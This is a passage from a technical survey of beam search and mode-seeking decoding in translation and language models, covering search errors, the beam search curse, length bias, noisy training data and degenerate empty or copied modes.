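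Probability was also much more concentrated in grammar correction than in translation. On average, the most probable correction had 40% of the model's probability, and a beam of width 3 is certain to find a mode that probable. In one of the two grammar test sets, the ten outputs of a beam of width 10 together held more than half of the probability for about three quarters of the sentences. In translation, even 1,000 outputs held half of the probability for only a tiny fraction of sentences.

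The comparison doesn't control for other differences between the tasks. A corrected sentence mostly copies the input, so many of its tokens are easy to predict, and the two kinds of model learned from different data. Stahlberg and colleagues therefore also looked for the same pattern among sentences within each task. For test sentences with answers written by several people, they measured ambiguity as the average number of edits needed to turn one person's answer into another's, divided by the average length of the answers. The measure is 0 if everyone writes the same sentence.

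More ambiguous sentences had more search errors, even among sentences of similar length, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between ambiguity and greedy search errors was 0.24 for English–German translation and just under 0.2 for grammar correction. Ambiguity correlated more strongly with the total probability of the 100 outputs from a wide beam, at −0.53 for translation. The ambiguity measure for translation compares only two human translations of each sentence, a rough way to estimate how many good translations exist, so it may understate the true relationship.

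The same study also compared the top 100 outputs from beam search with the true top 100. For every task and language pair except Finnish–English, the total probabilities of the two lists were within 0.001 of each other. As with the coverage measured by Ott and colleagues, beam search can miss the mode and still come this close, because the modes it misses are improbable. But a difference of 0.001 could include all the replies of a kind that a model gives once in 10,000 times.

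### What remains unmeasured in chat and reasoning models

We can't apply the miss rates from these studies to a current chat model. The models they tested were small, with 121 million parameters in the 2022 study, and each did a single task whose input largely determined the output. A chat model gets both factual questions with one right answer and requests for stories, which have many good answers. The results above suggest its miss rate would vary greatly from prompt to prompt.

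Most of the search errors in translation also depended on the models' relatively high probability of ending the output immediately. Later training can change that probability a great deal without otherwise making the search easier or harder. A chat model that almost never begins with the end token could have far fewer search errors than the translation models, or its long replies could produce many errors of another kind.

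Reasoning models raise a further problem because they write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The most probable complete output is one particular chain and its answer, which may not be the answer the model gives most often. Suppose one chain leads to "yes" with probability 0.01, and 1,000 others lead to "no" with probability 0.0005 each. The most probable output then contains "yes", but the model answers "no" fifty times as often. Missing the most probable output might therefore be no evidence about whether beam search found the model's most common answer.

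*MAP's not dead yet* applies exact search to models as large as 7 billion parameters, but it describes the modes themselves rather than how often beam search misses them. Nobody appears to have published that miss rate for a current chat or reasoning model.

*BEAVER* comes closest. It searched five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts designed to draw out toxic text, insecure code or private email addresses. For toxicity and code, each search was meant to run until no unfinished reply had a probability above 0.001, but could make at most 2,500 calls to the model. On every model, the search reached that threshold for at least 295 of 300 toxicity prompts and at least 251 of 300 code prompts.

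A search like this can identify the mode. If it has found a complete reply with a probability of at least 0.001, and no unfinished reply has a probability above 0.001, then no unexplored reply can be more probable. But *BEAVER*'s results concern its bounds on total probability, not the mode or a beam's failure to find it.

Two shortcuts would also make it harder to identify the most probable reply. The program cut off replies at 32 tokens and counted the pieces as complete, so the most probable item it found could be the start of a longer reply. It also discarded the least probable tokens at each step, up to 1% of the probability. If the end token had a probability of 0.005 at the first step, the program could discard the empty reply even if that was the most probable one. The bounds remain correct because the program adds the discarded probability to the upper bound, and bounding a total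 doesn't require identifying the most probable reply.

For reasoning models, the same study sampled chains of reasoning and then searched only the answers that could follow each one. This keeps the search short, but the results depend on which chains were sampled.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also bounds a total probability. Its method uses a model's internal activations to explore first the partial replies that seem most likely to become harmful. It gives a proven lower bound on the total probability of harmful replies, but doesn't look for the most probable reply.

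Other recent work offers only indirect evidence about the mode:

- *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) examined beams of up to width 7 in NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model, for translation from English into 124 languages. The wider beam improved quality for roughly half of them. The gain in probability was larger for languages that are distant from English or have complex word forms, which suggests that narrow beams fall further short of the mode there. Without exact search, there is no telling how far.
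- Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, ran beams of width 1 to 3 on Qwen and Olmo models with up to 8 billion parameters. They compared the probability of an output with whether it was correct, not with the probability of the mode. Their beam search also used length normalization, so it wasn't a search for the mode in the first place.
- *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that each model's greedy answer to a puzzle about trains was more probable than a correct solution that the study supplied. It suggests that greedy decoding may be quite effective at finding the mode in well-defined problems. One alternative on one puzzle is far too little evidence for that, since any of the other possible answers could be more probable still.

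Length is the main obstacle to measuring the miss rate directly, because exact search can discard very few partial sequences when even the most probable sequence has a low probability. Zenn and Geiping let their models write up to 3,072 tokens, and a reply of that length has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ even if its tokens average a probability of 0.99.

On a large model, a tester can still prove in some cases that a beam missed the mode, by finding any complete reply more probable than the one the beam returned. That reply could come from a wider beam, from random samples or from adding the end token to a partial reply. Repeating this over many prompts gives a minimum miss rate, which could be well below the true rate.

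A tester can also sometimes prove that beam search found the mode. The counting argument guarantees this when a beam of width B returns a reply with a probability of at least 1/B, provided that the guarantee covers the search's stopping rule. For a beam of width 20, the threshold is 5%. Many short factual answers could meet it, but a chatbot's reply of several hundred tokens rarely would.

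## Why wider beams produce worse text

Output quality falls once the beam grows past a small width, a problem called the beam search curse. This surprised researchers because older translation systems had benefited from wide beams. Those systems assembled sentences from tables of translated phrases and, according to Yang and colleagues, used beams of 100 to 500.

Koehn and Knowles listed the problem last in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017). They tested systems for eight language pairs and found that the best beam width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Beyond that, quality fell in almost every case, mainly because the translations became shorter. A year later, Yang and colleagues named the problem the "beam search curse", and the name is still in use. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026)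 calls the curse a paradox because a wider beam explores more of the possible translations.

### How far quality falls

*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) measured the fall over an unusually large range of beam widths. In the table, "length" is the length of the output divided by the length of the human translations.

| Beam width | 10 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 1,000 |
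|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian–English, BLEU | 24.9 | 23.8 | 23.3 | 22.5 | – | 3.7 |
| Russian–English, length | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – | 0.31 |
| French–English, BLEU | 30.0 | 28.9 | 25.4 | 21.9 | 19.4 | – |
| French–English, length | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.64 | – |
| English–French, BLEU | 25.8 | 26.1 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 24.3 | – |
| English–French, length | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | – |

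At a beam width of 1,000, 37.3% of the Russian–English translations were empty. As the beam widened, the English–French system's BLEU score rose at first because its output had been slightly too long, and fell only once the output became too short.

Ott and colleagues saw BLEU drop from 41.6 at width 5 to 33.5 at width 200 on 500 English–French sentences. In *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Curse and Search Errors with Model Errors*, He, Sun and colleagues (2023) found smaller drops when they tested Transformers at widths 5 and 100. Their larger model fell from 28.9 to 27.4 for English–German and from 33.8 to 33.2 for German–English. The sizes of the drops aren't strictly comparable because these studies used different data and, as Kasai and colleagues point out, beam search programs stop by different rules.

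He and colleagues also compared the translations sentence by sentence. Of 3,004 English–German sentences, the wider beam lowered the BLEU score of 530, raised it for 506 and left 1,968 unchanged. The score was about as likely to rise as to fall when the wider beam's translation was only slightly more probable, but it usually fell when the translation was much more probable. The overall loss therefore comes from a few sentences whose translations became much more probable.

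### Short outputs score higher

Every added token lowers a translation's probability, so a translation that leaves something out has an advantage over a complete one. Yang and colleagues showed that a wider beam increases this advantage in two ways. It keeps more candidates, so the end token appears among them earlier and the search collects more short translations. The search then ranks the finished translations by probability, which favors the shortest.

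*Neural Machine Translation* (2019) gives an example from an English–German system. Greedy decoding produced "Ihr Mann ist ein ehemaliger Stadtrat der Tory", which calls someone's husband a former Tory councillor. The model assigned a higher probability to the same sentence without "der Tory". Greedy decoding missed this shorter version because "der" was the most probable token after "Stadtrat". A wide beam kept both options and returned the incomplete sentence.

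Murray and Chiang's figures suggest that missing text accounts for the whole drop in their systems' BLEU scores. BLEU multiplies a score for matching words and phrases by a brevity penalty, which is e^(1 − 1/r) when the length ratio r is below 1. For Russian–English, the penalty is about 0.89 at width 10 and 0.11 at width 1,000. Without the penalty, the matching score rises from about 28 at width 10 to about 34 at width 1,000. Most of the text was missing at the larger width, but what remained matched at least as well as before. METEOR, another quality metric, also fell, from 30.9 to 12.8, so the loss isn't an artifact of BLEU's penalty.

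Quality fell much less for short sentences, because their translations have fewer tokens and each token lowers the translation's probability. For Russian–English sentences of up to 10 words, widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered the BLEU score by less than 2 points.

### Why the model can't take back an early mistake

A perfect translation model would give incomplete translations so little probability that the advantage they get from being shorter wouldn't matter. Murray and Chiang argue that real models fall short partly because of local normalization, which means that the probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to 1 after every prefix. If a model gives a prefix too much probability, later steps can only divide that total among the continuations, not reduce it. Researchers call this error label bias.

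Murray and Chiang illustrate this problem with a toy model that translates the French *un hélicoptère* one word at a time. When the model has read only *un*, it has to choose between "a" and "an" without the noun that determines which is right. Suppose it gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The next word could be "helicopter", "chopper" or "whirlybird" after "a", but only "autogyro" after "an". If the first three are equally probable, each translation beginning with "a" has a total probability of 0.2, while "an autogyro" has 0.4. A beam of width 2 keeps both articles and returns the mistranslation "an autogyro", which greedy decoding avoids by dropping "an" at the first step.

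The end token is an extreme case of this, because no later tokens can divide its probability. In another of Murray and Chiang's examples, the sentence is "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing". The empty translation ranked 622nd at the first step, so a narrow beam drops it there. But by the third step the correct translation had a lower score than the empty one, so a beam of width 1,000, which keeps both, outputs the empty translation.

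They expected the problem to be worse in models trained on less data, which are more likely to misjudge a prefix. Their results only partly support this. Widening the beam from 10 to 150 lowered the score by 2.4 BLEU points for the model trained on all the Russian–English data and by 3.6 for the one trained on half of it, but by only 1.9 for the one trained on a tenth.

The training method can add to the bias. Label smoothing, a common technique, trains a model to reserve a little probability for every token, even when the right one is obvious. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, show that this implicitly penalizes longer outputs. Suppose a model learns to give the right token a probability of 0.9 and to spread the remaining 0.1 over a vocabulary of 32,000. Even a perfect translation then loses a tenth of its probability with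 every token, while the empty translation, which is only an end token, has a probability of about 3 in a million. After roughly 120 tokens, the perfect translation is less probable than the empty one. This limit is the same however long the source sentence is.

Liang and colleagues corrected the probabilities after training, which raised scores by up to 0.3 BLEU at width 4 and up to 2.8 at width 200. But smoothing can't be the only cause. In experiments by He and colleagues, models trained without it predicted about 95% of tokens correctly on sentences from their own training data. On those sentences, exact search with a minimum length still scored 1.3 BLEU points below a beam of width 5 for English–German. The gap was 3.2 points for a normally trained model on new sentences.

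### Copied sentences in the training data

Translation systems learn from pairs of sentences, and some pairs collected from the web contain the same text twice. Ott and colleagues found that in 1.1% to 2.0% of the pairs in two standard data sets, the supposed translation was largely a copy of the source. A model trained on such data assigns a low probability to starting a copy but a very high probability to continuing one.

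If the first copied word has a probability of 0.01 and the rest of the copy is nearly certain, the whole copy has a probability of about 0.01. A good 30-token translation that averages 0.85 per token has a probability of 0.0076, so beam search returns the copy if the beam is wide enough to keep its first word. In the English–French model, the first copied word had a probability close to the rate of copies in the data, and later words became almost certain after about three tokens. The share of copies in the output rose from 2.6% with greedy decoding to 3.5% at width 20.

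Ott and colleagues tested the cause by adding copies of source sentences to a data set that had none. Without the added copies, quality improved as the beam widened. Replacing 1% of the translations with copies lowered the score by 3.3 BLEU points at width 20. Replacing 10% cut the score by more than half at every beam width they tried, though it fell less with greedy decoding. On the full data set, filtering out bad training pairs and discarding outputs that shared at least half their words with the source removed most of the drop from wider beams.

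This is strong evidence that copying can cause the curse, but not that it is the only cause. Ott and colleagues ranked translations by a length-normalized score, which had already removed much of the advantage of short translations. Yang and colleagues object that copies appear only in European-language data sets, whereas quality also fell in their Chinese–English system. Both results can hold if wide beams reach different errors in different systems. Copies are low-entropy distractors, a rare kind of bad output with very few variants, which the next section covers.

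### Unlikely first tokens

Early stopping and copying both begin with a token to which the model assigns low probability and continue with tokens to which it assigns very high probability. In *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, Cohen and Beck (2019) found this pattern in three tasks, which *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) lists as translation, image captioning and summarization. Wider beams produced more outputs with very unlikely tokens near the start followed by likely ones, and these outputs tended to score worse on quality than less probable outputs without the pattern.

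They measure how unusual a token is by its discrepancy, the gap in log-probability between the most probable token at that step and the token in the output:

dₜ = max_v log P(v|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log P(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the best first token has a probability of 0.5 and the first word of a copy has 0.01, the discrepancy is log 50, or about 3.9. A narrow beam usually drops a candidate that far behind, but a wide beam keeps it. The candidate can then overtake the others if its next tokens are nearly certain, and it has more steps to catch up when the unlikely token comes near the start.

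Cohen and Beck changed beam search so that it couldn't use tokens with large discrepancies, and quality no longer fell as the beam widened. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than the pattern alone. However, it doesn't explain why outputs with unlikely beginnings are often bad, and the reason may differ between tasks. The restriction also makes beam search less useful for finding rare behavior, because it excludes every reply with an unlikely beginning, whatever its content.

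### Length normalization and word rewards

Most remedies change the score so that long outputs don't lose merely because they are long. Write s(y) for the log-probability of an output y with n tokens. Murray and Chiang describe three common corrections:

- Length normalization divides by the length: s(y) / n.
- Google's translation system used a milder version, s(y) / ((5 + n)/6)^α, where α sets the strength of the correction.
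- A word reward adds a constant γ for every token: s(y) + γn.

In the earlier comparison, an empty reply has probability 0.001 and a 20-token reply has an average probability of 0.7 per token. Their log-probabilities are −6.9 and −7.1, so the empty reply wins. Length normalization changes the scores to −6.9 and −0.36, while adding a reward of 0.7 per token changes them to −6.2 and 6.9. The longer reply wins easily in both cases.

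A token raises the rewarded score whenever its probability is above e^(−γ). For Russian–English at width 10, Murray and Chiang's best value of γ was 0.716, so any token with a probability above about 0.49 raised the score. They tuned γ by repeatedly translating a small set of sentences, raising γ when the output was too short and lowering it when the output was too long. The best value depended on the system and the beam width, so γ needs adjusting whenever either changes.

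The table gives BLEU scores at the narrowest and widest beams they tried for each system.

| Translation | Widths | No correction | Length normalization | Word reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian–English | 10 → 1,000 | 24.9 → 3.7 | 26.2 → 25.3 | 26.5 → 25.7 |
| German–English | 10 → 75 | 29.6 → 28.2 | 30.7 → 30.9 | 30.3 → 30.6 |
| French–English | 10 → 200 | 30.0 → 19.4 | 30.7 → 30.7 | 29.4 → 29.8 |
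| English–French | 10 → 200 | 25.8 → 24.3 | 25.4 → 25.5 | 25.5 → 25.5 |

Both corrections removed nearly all of the loss, which is good evidence that length was the main problem in these systems. Even with the corrections, wider beams brought almost no benefit and took many times the computation.

Length normalization worked less well elsewhere. Koehn and Knowles found that it moved the best width to between 30 and 50 for almost all their language pairs, but quality still fell beyond that. In Yang and colleagues' Chinese–English system, output at widths around 40 was still 0.88 times the right length, partly because the search stopped while a longer translation could still overtake the best finished one. Continuing until that was impossible raised the test-set score from 34.3 to 35.1.

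They did better by predicting the right length from the source sentence. One method adds the word reward only up to the predicted length. Another, which they recommend for its simplicity, combines length normalization with BLEU's brevity penalty, using the predicted length instead of the human translation's. It scored 35.8 at widths around 15 and 36.2 at widths around 40, so the wider beam helped slightly with this method.

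#### Why exact search still fell short

Even with length normalization, Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search scored 0.6 points lower on the easier half of a test set than an ordinary beam of width 10 without normalization. A beam that used the normalized score did no better than the exact search, so the thoroughness of the search didn't cause the gap. The ordinary beam scored higher because its translations already had the right length on average, while normalization made them 3% too long. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalization corrects the length without fixing the underlying fault in the model. The small gap is modest support for that conclusion, but other evidence also supports it.

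In one example from He and colleagues, the model's translation and the human one differ by a single word ("of the countries" against "in the countries"). A reader would hardly notice the difference, but the model gave the human version about a ninetieth of the probability it gave its own. He and colleagues also compared the best translation in a beam of 100 with the best in a beam of 5, judging each by its similarity to the human translation. The w
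ider beam's advantage grew as training progressed. It contained better translations, but ranking by probability failed to select them.

In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) therefore train the model itself to give better translations higher probabilities. They collect several translations of each training sentence, rate them with an automatic quality metric, and use the ratings in training. About 2,000 sentences per language were enough to improve a 13-billion-parameter translation model on every language pair they list. For English–German at beam width 5, the model scored 94.2 on the XCOMET quality metric, compared with 92.5 for the standard version.

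### General-purpose language models

It is less clear how far the curse affects large language models. *Salute the Classic* (2024) revisited Koehn and Knowles's six challenges, mostly with Llama 2 models trained to translate German into English, and concluded that the beam search problem may not apply to these models.

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) found a different kind of harm in the chat model Command R. The model was asked to reply in a language other than that of the prompt. For languages outside the Indo-European family, the share of replies with no line in the wrong language fell from 73.9% with greedy decoding to 65.6% with a beam of width 10. But wider beams reduced the number of stray words from other languages, and beam search at its best width did better than top-p sampling.

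Beam search also tends to produce repetitive text, according to Wang and colleagues. They link its weakness in dialogue and story generation to text length, which varies far more in those tasks than in translation.

### Beams over reasoning steps

Beam search can also choose among whole steps of reasoning instead of single tokens. The program writes several possible next steps, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* that errors in these scores can make a wider beam give worse results.

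In their method, each of k partial solutions gets k possible next steps, so the program chooses from n = k² candidates. They assume that one candidate is correct and that its true quality is higher than that of the others by Δ. Each score equals the true quality plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score among the n − 1 wrong candidates is then above their true quality by about

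σ √(2 log(n − 1))

The correct candidate gets no such advantage on average, because it is only one draw. The more wrong candidates there are, the more likely it is that at least one gets a lucky score. Setting this inflation equal to Δ gives the largest pool for which they expect search to help:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

A beam of width 4 produces 16 candidates, for which the formula requires a quality advantage of at least 2.33σ. That formula is an approximation for large pools, and the paper's more precise formula gives an inflation of only about 1.77σ for 16 candidates.

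The table compares two scorers by the percentage of questions answered correctly, out of 5,975 from ten subjects. Perplexity scoring ranks reasoning higher the more predictable it is to the model itself. The other scorer is a process reward model, a separate model trained to judge whether a step is correct.

| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 | Change, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
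| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 | −5.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Trained | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 | +8.9 |

With perplexity scoring, widening the beam did not improve results and may have made them worse. The losses are uncertain because the standard error at width 4 was 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. With the trained scorer, all three models did best at width 4.

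The candidates often had nearly the same perplexity. In 44.3% of the 2,770 choices that Mistral made on biology questions, the two best scores were less than 0.1 apart. On one question, the search rejected a correct line of reasoning for a wrong one that scored 0.009 better.

This mechanism differs from length bias. Log-probability systematically favors short outputs, so a formula can correct for length. Perplexity already normalizes for length by averaging over tokens, and it still performed badly here. Random errors have no fixed direction to correct, so Dalal and colleagues recommend a more accurate scorer.

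But random errors alone don't explain why search would do worse than a single sample. Suppose the correct step is better than 15 wrong ones by exactly σ. The formula for n̂ gives a limit of fewer than 3 candidates, so a pool of 16 should be far too large. Yet by our calculation, the correct step gets the highest score about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. Under the assumptions Dalal and colleagues make, choosing the highest score always beats choosing at random. For search to do worse than a single sample, the scorer has to systematically favor some wrong steps. Perplexity might do this by giving better scores to repetitive or generic reasoning, but Dalal and colleagues don't test that. They do call their limit conservative and accept that search may still help beyond it.

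They also didn't measure Δ or σ, so they inferred the useful width for each scorer from the accuracy results instead of predicting it. They tested no width above 4, because one subject at that width already took about a week on a single GPU. The experiments therefore don't show at what width, if any, the trained scorer would stop helping.

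## Why the most probable sequence is often a bad one

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that a model could learn its training data perfectly and still have a degenerate mode, meaning that its most probable output is useless as text, such as an empty reply or a copy of the prompt. (MAP, short for "maximum a posteriori", is a common name for decoding that looks for the mode.) So when a translation system's most probable output is empty, that does not necessarily mean the model has learned badly.

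### How a rare bad output becomes the mode

Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Many prompts have an enormous number of good replies. These replies share the available probability, so each one gets very little.
2. A small fraction of the training data is bad, for instance because a reply is missing or repeats the prompt.
3. Some kinds of bad reply have very few variants. There is only one empty reply, and only one exact copy of a given prompt, so a single string gets all the probability of its kind.
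4. A perfectly trained model gives each reply the probability it has in the process that produced the data, and this includes the bad replies.

So one bad string can be more probable than any single good reply, even if bad replies are very rare as a group. Yoshida and colleagues call such strings low-entropy distractors. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, so a low-entropy kind of output has few variants.

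The fourth premise describes what ordinary training aims for. Aboulalaâ explains that training minimizes a measure of the difference between the model's distribution and the data's, and that this measure is zero only when the two are equal. The measure includes no reward for quality.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose there are N good texts, all equally probable, and M bad ones, also equally probable. Let ε be the noise rate, the share of examples that are bad. Each good text then has probability (1 − ε)/N and each bad one has ε/M, so the mode is a good text as long as

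ε < 1 / (1 + N/M)

If a short sentence has 20 equally likely correct translations and 10 equally likely bad ones, the most probable translation is a bad one only when more than 1/(1 + 20/10), or 1/3, of the data is bad. At exactly 1/3, all 30 texts have probability 1/30.

The abstract of a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ good versions and, again, 10 bad ones. The limit then falls to 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is bad, each bad text has probability 10⁻¹³ and each good one about 7.9 × 10⁻³¹, so a bad text is about 10¹⁷ times as probable as a good one. Sampling from this model would produce a bad abstract once in a trillion draws, but an exact search for the mode would return one every time.

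The second case is too pessimistic because real texts are not equally probable. To be the mode, a distractor has to beat the most probable good text, not an average one. *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida's thesis, gives an example in which the two differ widely. Each sentence has four words, and each word is either a common one with probability 10% or one of 90 rare ones with probability 1% each. About 66% of sentences consist of four rare words, and each of those has a probability of one in 100 million. The sentence made of the four common words has a probability of one in 10,000. But as texts get longer, even the most probable one soon becomes easy to beat. With 20 words, its probability is only 10⁻²⁰.

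### Noise in real training data

The argument matters only if real data contain enough distractors. The thesis reports distractors in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings used to train many translation systems. About 0.39% of the 1.9 million German–English pairs match a German text with an empty English one. The empty text is the most common "translation" in the English half.

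At that rate, if eight yes-or-no choices of wording produce 256 equally good translations, an empty translation is more probable than any one of them. Cleaning the data helps less than one might expect, because a long translation can have many more good versions. A 500-character translation with one such choice every 25 characters has 2²⁰, or about a million. The rate of empty translations would have to fall below one in a million for a good version to be the most probable output.

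If developers delete every empty translation from the training data, a model that still gives empty translations some probability is wrong about that data. The thesis argues that this may be a reasonable mistake. Europarl also has translations that break off early, such as a German clause meaning "And the lyrics continue" paired with the English text "And". Someone who had seen many of these would not be very confident that a new batch contained no empty translations.

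Chatbots may have the same problem, even though they also learn from human ratings. The thesis considers the request "Write a sonnet about NLP" and assumes one yes-or-no choice for each of 100 words, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ good sonnets. The reply "I can't" is then more probable than a typical one of these sonnets unless its probability is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. In an idealized version of training, the model learns to write only replies that raters gave top marks. The probability of "I can't" is then at least the chance that the original model writes it times the chance that a rater gives it top marks by mistake. For that product to be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, one of the two chances would have to be below about one in a quadrillion.

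Real chatbots write less varied text than this assumes. Of 20 sonnets that GPT-4 wrote for this prompt in July 2023, 18 began with "Upon". If a model repeats itself that much, its most probable sonnet may well be more probable than any distractor. Refusals are a likely exception because their wording varies so little. The thesis suggests that a refusal could be the most probable sequence even when the total probability of refusing is only 1%.

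### Exact modes of larger models

Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable outputs of five models. MarianMT translates from Chinese to English, and a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters writes the last sentence of a five-sentence story. The other three, LLaMA, Alpaca and Guanaco, each have 7 billion parameters and received the same 1,000 instructions. LLaMA is a general language model, and Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of it trained further to follow instructions.

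| Model | Mode is empty | Average probability of an empty reply |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | 57.7% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| GPT-2, stories | 28.7% | 4 to 5 in 10,000 |
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Alpaca-7B | 16.0% | 1.8 in 100,000 |
| Guanaco-7B | 7.7% | 2.5 in a million |

Guanaco is the most striking case. It almost never gives an empty reply, yet an empty reply is the most probable one for 77 of the 1,000 prompts. LLaMA's high figure is less surprising because the model wasn't trained to follow instructions, and in ordinary web text a document may end at that point.

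The number of good replies explains the results for Alpaca and Guanaco better than length does. Alpaca's most probable reply to a request to recite the Declaration of Independence is 151 tokens long, all from the preamble. Its most probable reply to a request for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University is empty. A good paragraph could be much shorter than 151 tokens, but there are many ways to write one and only one correct text of the Declaration. Across the 1,000 prompts, the most probable reply from Alpaca or Guanaco was empty only where the model's samples had low probabilities, which means the model spread its probability over many replies. LLaMA's most probable reply was also empty for some prompts with more predictable replies.

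The larger models had other degenerate modes. For 46 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a tag meaning "no output", a low-entropy distractor that can be traced to the 28 of its 52,000 training examples that contain it. In random samples of ten non-empty modes per model, four of LLaMA's repeated all or part of the prompt, and two of Guanaco's were just a phrase from it. When the search excluded LLaMA's empty reply, 17.2% of the modes were a single typesetting command that closes a block of code, so removing one distractor may only reveal another.

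### The best output of a given length

If degenerate modes merely hide good text, a search that excludes them should find it. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching for the length-conditional mode, the most probable output with exactly L tokens:

argmax P(y | x, |y| = L)

For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, MarianMT's most probable outputs were as follows. We converted the log-probabilities to probabilities.

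| Length in tokens | Probability, per 100,000 | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 37 | (empty) |
| 4 | 9.9 | Four people died |
| 6 | 5.7 | Four people were killed. |
| 8 | 3.1 | In Thailand, four people died. |
| 10 | 2.4 | A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. |
| 12 | 6.8 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. |

The empty translation is only about five times as probable as a good 12-token translation. The story model did even better, as all 30 length-conditional modes in a random sample were grammatical and fitted the story.

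The search could not go beyond 12 tokens because, as with Stahlberg and Byrne's minimum lengths, it could no longer discard many candidates early. Twelve tokens is enough for the story endings but not for most translations. Yoshida and colleagues also looked at ten random sentences for which MarianMT's mode was empty and the human translation had 25 to 35 tokens. Eight of the ten 12-token modes were grammatical, though they often left out much of the meaning.

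They conclude that, once empty outputs are excluded, the most probable outputs of these two models are not degenerate in other ways, but one of their own examples suggests otherwise. Even with the length fixed at 10 tokens, the most probable translation of a sentence about the possible sale of a steelworks was "Chargé d'affaires a.i.", a diplomatic title that looks like a stock phrase from the training data.

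Their theory also predicts more trouble at lengths they couldn't test. They mention a model that copies the source sentence with a probability of one in a billion. The copy would be far less probable than the 12-token translation in the table, but about as probable as a 30-token translation that averages 0.5 per token. For longer translations with the same average, the copy would be more probable, and fixing the length wouldn't exclude it because a copy is about as long as a translation.

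For realistic lengths, they turned to an approximate method. Conditional beam search ranks each partial output by

log P(partial output | x) + log P(the finished output has the desired property | partial output)

A small classifier, trained on the model's own outputs, estimates the second term. The desired property can be a length or something more general, such as being a real answer. With a beam of width 5 and the human translation's length as the target, this method found a more probable translation than ordinary beam search for 62.5% of sentences and a less probable one for 26.4%. It scored 63.9 on BLEURT, a learned quality metric, compared with 59.9 for ordinary beam search, while the BLEU scores were almost equal.

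They then applied it to LLaMA, with a classifier that predicted whether a separate model would rate the finished reply highly. Human raters preferred the resulting replies to those of ordinary beam search in 55.0% of comparisons, and preferred the ordinary ones in 30.5%. So replies of realistic length can be both fairly probable and good. But we don't know whether the single most probable reply of that length is good, because beam search can miss it.

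### The typical set

A random sample is almost never the mode, whether or not the mode is any good. The thesis illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with exactly 60 heads, but there are about 10²⁸ sequences with 60 heads. The number of heads is between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time, and getting 100 heads practically never happens.

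The outputs that do appear make up the typical set. If H is the entropy, which is the average of −log P(y) over random samples, the typical set contains every output y with

|−log P(y) − H| < δ

for some small δ. These outputs are about as improbable as a sample usually is. The mode is more probable than that, so it lies outside the set unless a few outputs hold most of the probability.

In a long text, the most probable sequence can also have a much higher average probability per token than a typical sample. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) reports that the average of −log P over the tokens of a long generated text is very likely to be close to the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions along that text. Suppose that at each of 100 steps one token has probability 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each. The most probable sequence uses the leading token every time, so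 its geometric mean probability per token is 0.9. A typical sample uses one of the other tokens about ten times, so its geometric mean is about 0.57. The typical sample's total probability is around 10⁻²⁴, compared with about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the most probable sequence.

*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) compared −log P for each word in human-written text with the entropy of the model's prediction at that point. The differences centered near zero, so people's words were about as surprising to the model as words sampled from it would be. Text made only of the most probable words is more predictable than human writing.

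But a typical text isn't necessarily a good one. Yoshida and colleagues describe a collection of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A typical story has about ten mistakes, while the mode has none. The chance of sampling a story without mistakes is 0.9¹⁰⁰, again about 1 in 38,000 (their figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is a slip). Because the noise here has many variants instead of few, it appears in nearly all samples but not in the mode.

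### Model error

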